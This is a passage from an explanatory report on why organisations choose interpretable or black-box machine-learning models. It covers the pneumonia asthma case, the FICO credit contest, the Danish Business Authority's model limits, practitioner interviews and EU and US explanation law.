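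The project also tried a method that produces if-then rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than others.

A model that relied on this pattern could have caused deaths. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die when they receive intensive care, and 25% would die if they stayed at home. A model trained on hospital records estimates the 5%, so it ranks asthma patients among the safest to send home. The doctor needs to know the 25%, but nobody can estimate it from the records because hospitals rarely sent these patients home.

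The project team judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression. The regression had learned the same pattern, but the team could correct it by changing the weight on asthma from negative to zero or a positive number.

The asthma problem alone would not have ruled out the network, because the team could have retrained it without asthma patients, removed the asthma column, or recorded every asthma patient as a death. But according to Caruana and colleagues, the team worried about errors that nobody had found. If pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and nobody could have checked this by reading the network.

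Caruana and colleagues are certain that the network had learned the asthma pattern, but they infer this from the rules. An analyst could have checked with an ICE plot for asthma. Plots for all 46 variables would have revealed other simple errors, but could have missed errors that depend on combinations of variables. These checks would have made the network safer to use without showing the team everything it had learned.

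### Repairing the model

The dataset that Caruana and colleagues reused describes 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% died. They trained two models on it: an ordinary GAM and one with added terms for ten pairs of variables, a type now called an EBM. They also tested the same methods on a much larger hospital dataset, to predict which patients would return within 30 days of going home.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
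|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GAM with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The table does not include the neural network, but a lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression would give it an AUC of about 0.86, about the same as the GAM with pairs. A readable model could have recovered nearly all the accuracy that the project gave up on this dataset. Caruana and colleagues report no GAM for the dataset on which the network led by 0.09, so a readable model might have been much less accurate than the network there.

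Most of the GAM's advantage over the regression came from the shapes of its curves. For the regression, medical experts had divided each continuous variable into ranges, such as ages 40 to 54. When Caruana and colleagues gave the GAM with pairs the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

The GAM also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Because asthma has its own term in the model, an analyst can set that term to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other curves. The software shifts every curve so that its average contribution is zero, so removing one does not raise or lower predictions overall. Deleting the asthma column and retraining would be less reliable, because the new model could recover part of the pattern from wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are also in the data.

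Nobody can use the hospital records to check whether the repair is right. The patients in the test data received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so the uncorrected model predicts their deaths well, and correcting it would probably lower its AUC. An organisation that chose by test score would therefore pick the dangerous version. Caruana (2017) similarly said in a talk that an imaginary model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, would not be safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

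Reading the GAM turned up other problems. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more intensive care. The 1990s team had noticed neither pattern, although it had chosen a model that people could read. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because the dataset contained no rates between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the data had apparently entered all normal rates as zero.

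The pneumonia model had 56 terms, few enough for an analyst to inspect. The model for predicting returns to hospital had 4,456, so Caruana and colleagues explained its predictions for three patients instead of showing every term. For each patient, they used the six terms that added most to the risk. This is enough to discuss a patient with a doctor, but an error like the asthma pattern could easily go unnoticed among thousands of terms.

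### A readable entry in a credit contest

FICO, the company behind the most widely used US credit score, held its Explainable Machine Learning Challenge in 2018. It gave contestants data on about 10,000 homeowners who had applied for a line of credit secured on their home. The data included 23 variables from credit bureau records, and contestants had to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years.

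According to the Inclusive Design Research Centre's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, contestants were supposed to build a complicated black box and explain it, but one team broke the rules by submitting a fully interpretable model. This was the Duke team, which included Rudin. In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) explain that each of the 23 variables already had a clear meaning, so an algorithm did not have to discover useful features, as it must with the pixels of an image. They saw no reason to build a black box because they expected most algorithms to perform about equally well on such data.

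Their model sorts the variables into ten groups, such as late payments or length of credit history. Within each group, an applicant receives points for each variable, and the model converts the total into a probability of default based on that group alone. It then combines the ten probabilities:

final risk = σ(b + w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₀r₁₀)

Here r₁ to r₁₀ are the groups' probabilities, the weights w show how much each group matters, b is a constant, and the function σ turns any number into a probability. This is the same calculation as in a small neural network with ten units, but it is easier to read because each variable feeds into only one unit and each unit has a meaning.

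The model also had to follow FICO's rules about the direction in which a factor can move the predicted risk. A longer credit history, for example, must never raise it. Suppose an applicant gets 0.3 risk points if their accounts are on average less than 69 months old, and another 0.4 if they are less than 48 months old. An applicant with an average of 40 months gets 0.7 points, one with 60 gets 0.3, and one with 80 gets none. As long as training does not allow negative points, the predicted risk can never rise as the history gets longer. The Duke team considers ordinary decision trees hard to adapt to such rules, a disadvantage in lending that accuracy scores do not show.

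The team's fuller account, *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), compares the model with others on ten splits of the data. The last row comes from *AI Explainability 360* (2021), which describes IBM's entry and reports a best accuracy of around 74% for any model.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Duke's model with ten groups | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| The same kind of model without groups | 73.6% | 0.805 |
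| Neural network with two layers | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| IBM's two rules | 72% | Not given |

The network made about seven more mistakes per 1,000 applicants than Duke's model, a difference too small to matter much. Duke's model did significantly better than a CART tree, a random forest and boosted trees, although all the scores were close. All these models used yes-or-no variables the team had created, such as "less than 48 months". Every method did better with these variables than with the original numbers, so preparing the data carefully helped the black boxes too.

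### Who won, and what the judges measured

IBM's team came first with a model that was readable, like Duke's, and consisted of two rules with three conditions each. FICO named winners from IBM, Duke and New York University. One of its vice presidents concluded that the winners had shown that complex algorithms can be explainable, although IBM's model was simple.

The judges showed each entry's explanations, without the model's predictions, to data scientists who knew the field and asked them to guess the predictions. *AI Explainability 360* reports that correct guesses counted for 70% of the score and speed for 30%. A model with two short rules has an obvious advantage in such a test. The score did not measure how well a model predicted defaults, so the result shows that the rules were easy to follow, but not that they were the best choice for a lender.

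The Duke team, which received a separate FICO Recognition Award, criticised the winning rules in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* for leaving out late payments and most of the applicant's credit history, and for giving a yes or no where a loan officer would want a probability. The team was a competitor, but its point about probabilities is sound, because a lender that charges riskier borrowers more needs to know whether an applicant's risk is 10% or 40%.

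Neither prize meant that FICO would use the model. Chen and colleagues doubted that it would want to, since a company may benefit from keeping its scoring method secret. They thought they might have served FICO's customers more than FICO itself. The contest therefore shows what a research team could build, but it is weak evidence of what a lender would choose when it has to explain refusals and protect its formula.

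One lending dataset is enough to disprove the claim that predicting credit risk always requires a black box, but not to establish how often a readable model will do as well. FICO's data are also unusual because the applicants had been screened to leave only people at risk of default, and about half of them did default. The documentation does not give the screening rule. A complex model might learn more from a bank's full set of applicants, with millions of records and a wider range of people.

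Even Duke's model is not fully transparent. One of its ten groups contains a single variable, the "external risk estimate", which appears to be a score from another model. An applicant with an estimate below 63 receives 1.799 points, and anyone can follow the calculation from there, but the model does not show why the estimate was below 63.

### How the Danish Business Authority chose its models

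The Danish Business Authority has about 700 employees and maintains a register of some 809,000 companies. In 2017 it set up a machine-learning laboratory to help staff find fraud and mistakes in the documents companies submit. *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) examines eight projects, using interviews with staff from 2018 to 2020. Case workers, who handle company files, proposed most of the problems to work on. The laboratory chose and built a model, and a steering committee decided whether to put it into use.

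| Project | Task | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Company registration | Find new companies that may commit fraud | Gradient boosting |
| Bankruptcy | Find companies in difficulty | Gradient boosting |
| Auditor's statement | Find incorrect valuations of assets | Random forest |
| Land and buildings | Find breaches of accounting policy | Random forest |
| Sector code | Check which industry a company belongs to | Neural network |
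| Signature | Check whether a founding document is signed | Neural network |
| ID verification | Read the text on an identity document | Ready-made software |
| Recommendation | Suggest content on the agency's website | Not yet chosen |

No project used a single decision tree, a regression or a GAM, although Asatiani and colleagues had selected the agency partly for its commitment to explainability. An earlier article about the same agency, *Challenges of Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box AI Systems* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2020), describes the gradient boosting model for company registration as explainable. A data scientist at the laboratory told the researchers that the team preferred algorithms that could at least show which factors mattered most. Showing those factors is a post-hoc explanation, and the 2021 article notes that boosting makes a decision tree far harder to explain.

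The agency had considered a deep neural network for this kind of task and rejected it as too complex to explain. Asatiani and colleagues write that such choices usually reduce performance only negligibly, but they publish no scores. In their example, the head of the laboratory recalled that gradient boosting "came out as number one" in the comparison. If so, the agency would have chosen it for its performance alone, and the example does not show that anyone gave up accuracy for explainability.

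The agency accepted a neural network for checking signatures because people can easily verify its answer. If a company asks why the agency rejected its document, a case worker can look at the page and reply that nobody has signed it, without knowing how the network reached that result. When the model flags a new company for suspected fraud, a case worker needs to know why, because they cannot see at a glance whether the company is honest.

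### Limits around an opaque model

Asatiani and colleagues call the agency's approach "envelopment", a term from robotics. A factory marks out the area a robot's arm can reach and keeps people out of it, so the robot does not have to recognise people. Similarly, an organisation can restrict an opaque model to conditions where its mistakes are rare or easy to catch. The agency used four kinds of limits.

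Limits on inputs keep out cases the model cannot handle. When an outside tester gave the signature model a picture of a wooden toy animal, the model classified it as a signed document. The laboratory then added a filter that checks whether an image shows a document before passing it to the model. Staff also improved the results for identity documents by first rotating badly angled photographs.

The agency limits the data its models learn from. It does not let them update themselves as new cases arrive. Instead, staff retrain them from time to time on data they have checked, and case workers help judge whether the data are still suitable. This prevents a model from picking up new errors unnoticed, but the model can become outdated between training rounds. One case worker recalled a wave of fraud among bakeries and said it no longer made sense to look for bakeries, because the fraudsters had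 moved on to other businesses.

The models' outputs are also limited. Each model reports a probability, and case workers can change the threshold at which some models raise a flag. They can also switch a model off, as they did with one whose results were useless. The laboratory took that model back for retraining.

Finally, the agency limits each model to one narrow task, so a fault is less likely to spread to other systems. A person makes every final decision that affects a company. The 2020 article recommends using a black box only if its opacity adds almost no danger to people, no law requires an explanation of how it works, and people can contain its effects and control its output.

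These limits let an organisation keep a more complex model that it cannot interpret. They work best when a person can quickly find out the right answer, as with a signature. A bank has to decide on a loan before it can know whether the borrower will default, and a personnel manager has to act before knowing whether an employee will resign.

Checking outputs can also miss documents that a model wrongly accepts with high confidence. According to the 2020 article, case workers checked the documents that the signature model rejected or classified with low confidence. Suppose 100 documents lack a signature, and the model rejects 95 but accepts the other five with high confidence. The case workers would never see those five. The toy animal was a wrong acceptance of this kind, and a tester found it. The 2021 article states that a case worker always verifies a model's suggestion, but the apartment-price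 experiments showed that people can also overlook a model's mistakes.

The limits might not have protected the asthma patients either. Their records were genuine, so an input filter would have let them through, and a low predicted risk would not have looked like a malfunction. A doctor might have overruled the model, or someone reviewing the training data might have remembered that asthma patients went to intensive care, but both safeguards depend on someone already knowing what people learned by reading the rules.

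Aalto University's *How To Realize Efficiency From AI Without Compromising Control and Safety*, a page for managers, presents the approach as a way to expand the use of advanced AI safely. Asatiani and colleagues are more cautious in their research. They studied one public agency, could not examine long-term effects, and did not compare error rates with and without the limits. The agency also partly funded the post of one of the researchers, a doctoral student. Citing Rudin, they advise organisations to try seriously to find an interpretable model first, because finding one is worth more than putting limits around a black box. In *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability*, Rinta-Kahila et al. (2025) later used case studies of AI projects to identify three ways to close the knowledge gaps that opaque models leave.

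### What a case can establish

One well-documented case, the asthma rule, is enough to prove that a model can predict held-out records well and still be dangerous to use, and that a person can discover the danger by reading the model. No benchmark could have revealed the danger, because a benchmark scores the model on records that contain the same pattern.

The asthma case does not show how common such errors are. A team that reads its model and finds nothing wrong has little to publish, so the case would be just as famous if one medical model in 200 had such a flaw as if half did. To estimate the share, researchers would need to sample models already in use, fit a GAM to the data behind each, and ask experts how many of the curves reflect past treatment or faulty records.

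The cases also do not show what would have happened under the other choice. No hospital used the pneumonia network to decide whom to admit, so nobody knows how many asthma patients it would have sent home, or how many other patients its better predictions would have saved. Those reporting the cases also had an interest in them, since Caruana and colleagues were presenting their own method and the Duke team was describing its own entry. This probably affects which cases become well known, though it does not make the asthma pattern or the contest scores less real.

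## What practitioners say and what the law requires

People who recommend readable models often argue that staff need to understand a model's predictions. Interviews and field studies support this, especially for the engineers who look for a model's faults. The same people often argue that the law requires readable models, but this claim is too strong. Organisations in the EU and the US must give reasons for certain decisions, but the main rules leave them free to choose the model.

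### Who uses explanations

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists, mostly in technology and finance, whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The other 30 or so described how their organisations used explanations of individual predictions. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and research groups.

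Engineers and data scientists were the main users of explanations. Before releasing a model, they checked whether the variables it relied on made sense. Of eight uses the study describes in a table, five served engineers, three served other staff such as loan officers and content moderators, and none served the people the decisions affected.

One company, for example, helped banks with credit-risk models. The banks' data scientists trained a model to the accuracy they wanted, and the company then calculated Shapley values, which SHAP estimates. Risk analysts checked that the model used the same variables a person would. Loan officers could see the explanations, but applicants could not.

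Organisations gave several reasons for keeping explanations from the public, including that some took too long to calculate and some might have let outsiders reconstruct personal data. One insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium, but the calculation was slow and often picked out highly unusual drivers who influenced everybody's premium. With a decision tree, the insurer could have told each driver which conditions put them in their leaf of the tree and what past customers in that leaf had claimed.

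Explanations also often disagreed with the views of experts, whose judgement most organisations treated as the standard. When an explanation surprises an expert, it may misdescribe the model, correctly describe a faulty model, or reveal something the expert did not know. The cause is easier to identify with a small tree, because the expert can see what the model does and only has to judge whether it is right.

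The study is better evidence of what people want from explanations than of why some organisations choose a tree. Bhatt and colleagues asked about methods for explaining single predictions, which an organisation with a small tree hardly needs. None of the organisations used a method that explains a whole model, although a tree gives that kind of explanation without extra work.

One firm used both readable and opaque models to detect drowsy drivers. It trained a separate deep network to recognise each sign of drowsiness, such as closed eyes or a yawn, and a simple model combined the signs into a prediction. Staff could see which signs had contributed to the prediction, but not how the networks had recognised them.

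### Recruiters and radiologists

A two-year ethnographic study followed developers at a large international organisation who set out to build a hiring system that would not rely on the judgement of recruitment experts. Building the system made both developers and experts think about how they reached their conclusions. The developers alternated between excluding the experts' knowledge and including it, and ended up combining it with machine learning. A readable model would presumably make such exchanges between developers and experts easier, as it did for the power engineers in New York, but the study did not compare types of model.

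Recruiters have other complaints. We Count, a project on AI and inclusion, summarises 2021 research on personnel staff who used hiring algorithms. Some were reluctant to use them because they did not trust the data or had too little control over which candidates the software matched to a job. A decision tree would let recruiters see the criteria for a match and ask for changes to them, but it would not correct inaccurate data.

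Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied radiologists in three departments of a major US hospital who used AI tools to diagnose breast cancer and lung cancer and to determine bone age. The tools' opacity hindered even these highly trained users. When a tool's output contradicts a radiologist's judgement without explanation, the radiologist has little basis for deciding which is right. This finding does not support using a decision tree, however, because the tools analyse images, and a tree did badly on the brain scans that Herm and colleagues used.

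### How well the evidence supports each reason

Organisations can have many reasons for preferring a readable model, and a random forest shares only some of the advantages of a single tree.

| Reason | Support | Small decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors | Strong, from interviews and documented cases | Yes | Partly, with plots and rankings |
| Contesting a decision | Good in principle, little evidence of use | Yes | Only with a separate method |
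| Persuading managers | Some, from interviews | Yes | Often, with a ranking of variables |
| Checking for discrimination | Mixed | Partly | Mostly by comparing outcomes |
| Lower maintenance costs | Plausible, but not measured | Yes, if it uses few variables | No |
| Lack of skilled staff | Weak | Yes, for a standard tree | Yes |
| Habit | Indirect | Yes, where trees are familiar | Yes, where forests are familiar |

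The best-supported reason for choosing an explainable model is that it helps people find errors. Data scientists told Bhatt and colleagues that they struggled to work out why a model did badly on certain cases. The pneumonia project shows that reading a model can reveal a dangerous pattern, whereas plots of a forest reveal only some faults of this kind.

A tree also makes a decision easier to contest. An employee whose high score depends on "regular overtime" can use time sheets to show that the record is wrong, and anyone can follow the corrected answer to a different leaf. In a forest, overtime may matter in 70 trees and be absent from 30, so the employee cannot tell what the correction would change until someone runs the forest again. The interviews contain little evidence of people contesting decisions, because they seldom received explanations. One company wanted explanations so that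 it could answer customers' complaints.

Reading a tree is only part of a check for discrimination. Suppose 60% of the women at a company work part-time, as do 10% of the men, and a tree flags every part-time employee as likely to leave. The tree contains no question about sex, yet it flags women six times as often as men. An analyst can find this by comparing the rates for women and men, and the comparison works equally well for a forest or a neural network. With a tree, the analyst can also see which question causes the difference.

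The argument about maintenance rests mainly on the number of variables. One data scientist suspected that 5 variables might work as well as 60. A tree that uses five variables needs only those five to be correct and up to date, whereas a forest of hundreds of trees is likely to use nearly every variable. Data scientists also worried that new data would drift away from the data the model had learned from. One organisation could measure the drift in each variable but wanted to know which drifting variables mattered to its model. If the model had been a small tree, the organisation could have seen which variables it used.

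A shortage of skilled staff gives an organisation little reason to choose readable models. Any analyst can build a standard tree or a random forest with a few lines of code. Building a very accurate readable model may take more skill than either, as Rudin acknowledges.

Managers' wishes matter, though not always for good reasons. A research scientist told Bhatt and colleagues that senior staff strongly promoted explainability, and the researchers add that it sometimes became a formality. A forest of decision trees with a ranking of variables could also satisfy such a formal requirement. The Danish Business Authority also preferred models that could at least show which factors mattered.

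Habit is harder to document, because few people give it as their reason in an interview. In finance, the review process may reinforce it. The data scientists there reported that internal risk and legal teams had to review every model before use, and reviewers probably ask fewer questions about a type of model they already know.

### What EU data protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least allow the person to have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic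 involved".

A company that automatically rejects job applicants is likely to fall under these rules, since the regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example. The rules probably do not cover a manager who has a friendly conversation with an employee because of a turnover score. Buying the score from another firm does not avoid the rules. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the EU's highest court held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

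In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what people are entitled to know. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it provided even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

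An expert appointed by a Vienna court listed what the company would have to disclose, at a minimum:

- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check the answer.

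The Court of Justice, however, ruled that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The complexity of the company's system did not excuse it from this duty. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

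The ruling therefore sets a standard for the explanation but does not require a particular type of model. An employer could not meet that standard by printing every tree in a random forest, or even one tree with a thousand leaves. A short path through a small tree, written in plain words, would come much closer to meeting it.

The case also shows that a readable model does not help the person affected if its owner keeps it secret. The expert's list includes a value for each factor and ranges that share a value, which suggests that the model was a points-based scorecard, one of the easiest kinds to follow. It was still a black box by Rudin's definition, because the woman could not see it.

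### The AI Act and decisions about employees

The EU's AI Act adds rules for systems that it classifies as high-risk. DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus* lists the high-risk uses in employment: recruitment, selecting candidates, evaluating performance, allocating tasks, monitoring workers, and deciding on promotion or dismissal. A turnover model used to help decide whom to promote would be covered, but one used only to identify teams that need better working conditions might not be.

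The main duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission had wanted the date to depend on when the standards became available, but the Parliament and the Council insisted on a fixed date, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

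Article 13, one of the postponed provisions, comes closest to demanding interpretable models. It requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately, but this doesn't extend to the model's whole structure. Article 14, on human oversight, refers to available interpretation tools and methods, so the legislators evidently expected some systems to need post-hoc explanations.

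Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a manager makes with the help of a score. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

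Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, and the 2026 amendment did not postpone it. An employee who is refused a promotion today would probably still struggle to use it, because the right covers only high-risk systems and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly afterwards. An employer that introduces a black box in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design might therefore never have to explain it under the Act. Public authorities, however, must bring even unchanged systems into line by 2 August 2030.

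The amendment also makes it easier to check for discrimination. Organisations may now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and they apply the required safeguards. They can use this data to compare outcomes between groups, whichever type of model they use.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down. Under the standard quoted by JD Supra, the explanation must "be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)" for the decision. The Act applies to credit, so it doesn't give rejected job applicants the same right.

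The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons for denying credit, even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. A lender that cannot give specific reasons might break the law by using such an algorithm at all.

The CFPB accepted complex models as long as lenders could explain their decisions, though its position is sometimes taken for a ban on black boxes. Orrick's *CFPB reminds creditors of ECOA adverse action notice requirements* (2022) reports the Bureau's remark that law-abiding companies had long used advanced computational methods and had been able to give their reasons.

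The Bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's library entry *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022). Lenders can no longer rely on this official interpretation, but they still have the duty itself, which comes from the Act and from Regulation B, the rules that implement it.

### Whether a post-hoc explanation is enough

A post-hoc explanation can be accurate enough to meet the standard the Court of Justice suggested. Suppose a random forest estimates an applicant's risk of default at 34%, and the lender refuses anyone above 30%. The lender changes the applicant's debt from €12,000 to €9,000 in the input, runs the forest again and gets 29%. It can then truthfully tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if the debt had been €3,000 lower. The forest itself made both predictions, whereas LIME relies on an imitation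 of the forest.

Such an account is called a counterfactual explanation. Bhatt and colleagues define it as the solution to a search problem:

minimise d(x, c), subject to f(c) ≠ f(x)

Here x is the applicant's data, c is the changed data, f is the model's decision, and d measures the size of the change. For a tree with eight leaves, a program can calculate the smallest change that leads to each leaf with the opposite decision, then choose the smallest of these, of which there are at most seven. The trees in a forest together divide applicants into far more groups, so programs usually search only some of the possibilities and may miss a smaller change. Programs may also suggest impossible changes, such as becoming five years younger. One healthcare organisation in the study dealt with this by letting experts specify which changes to allow.

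The American standard asks for something slightly different, because the lender has to identify the principal reasons. Even a readable model does not settle which ones those are. Take a scorecard on which more points mean a better risk:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average accepted applicant | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 15 | 45 | 50 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 20 | 30 | 60 |

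Suppose a credit scorecard gives an applicant 30 points fewer than the average accepted applicant for a short credit history, and 10 fewer for using too much credit. The short history is then the main reason for the low score. Compared with the maximum points for each factor, the losses are 35 and 40, so credit use becomes the main reason. SHAP, a method for explaining the predictions of models such as neural networks, also requires a point of comparison. A lender can list reasons from either type of model, but an applicant or regulator can check the scorecard's reasons with simple subtraction.

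Zhong and colleagues go further and argue that only completely faithful explanations, which reveal the reasoning the model actually used, can meet legal requirements in the US and the EU. This overstates the American wording, which requires the principal reasons, not the whole reasoning process. But they are right that a false reason cannot be a principal one. A lender that relies on LIME risks sending some applicants reasons that had nothing to do with the refusal. The EU standard creates a similar risk because it emphasises what the company "actually applied".

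The law therefore imposes no general requirement to use interpretable models. However, an interpretable model makes it easier to give true reasons and to prove that they are true, which may help a great deal in a dispute.

### Giving reasons without giving away the model

Companies have an incentive to reveal as little as possible, and a small tree is hard to keep secret. Suppose a lender uses a tree with eight leaves, four of which lead to refusal. If it tells each rejected applicant the full path to their leaf, four letters, one from each of those leaves, would reveal every ground for refusal. A competitor could collect them, and applicants could learn which answers to falsify. Four explanations of a forest's decisions would reveal much less.

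Zhong and colleagues worry that companies will keep using black boxes because truthful explanations could help an attacker copy a model. For example, if a lender explains that it refused an application because income was below $5,000, the attacker can apply again with an income of $5,001, see whether the decision changes, and use the new answer to choose the next condition to test.

The proposed solution is to give a narrower reason than the model used, for example by adding "aged 20 or under" to the income condition. But the lender's rule did not mention age, so the applicant may wrongly conclude that turning 21 would help. The explanation would then fail the test suggested by the Court of Justice, because the applicant would not learn how a change in their data would have affected the result. It might also give an American applicant a principal reason that played no part in the decision.

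A company cannot avoid explaining a decision just by claiming secrecy. Greenberg Traurig explained that under the CFPB's circular, which has since been withdrawn, a lender could not simply tell applicants that they had failed to meet its proprietary standards. In the Austrian case, Dun & Bradstreet argued that its trade secrets excused it from disclosing more. The Court of Justice ruled that a company making this argument must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. It also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever disclosure would endanger a trade secret.

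This procedure protects a readable model as well as an opaque one, because the authority can examine the whole tree while the applicant receives only the part relevant to their case. However, competitors could still reconstruct the tree by combining many applicants' explanations. A lender that depends on a secret formula therefore has a commercial reason to prefer an opaque model, even if a tree would predict defaults equally well.
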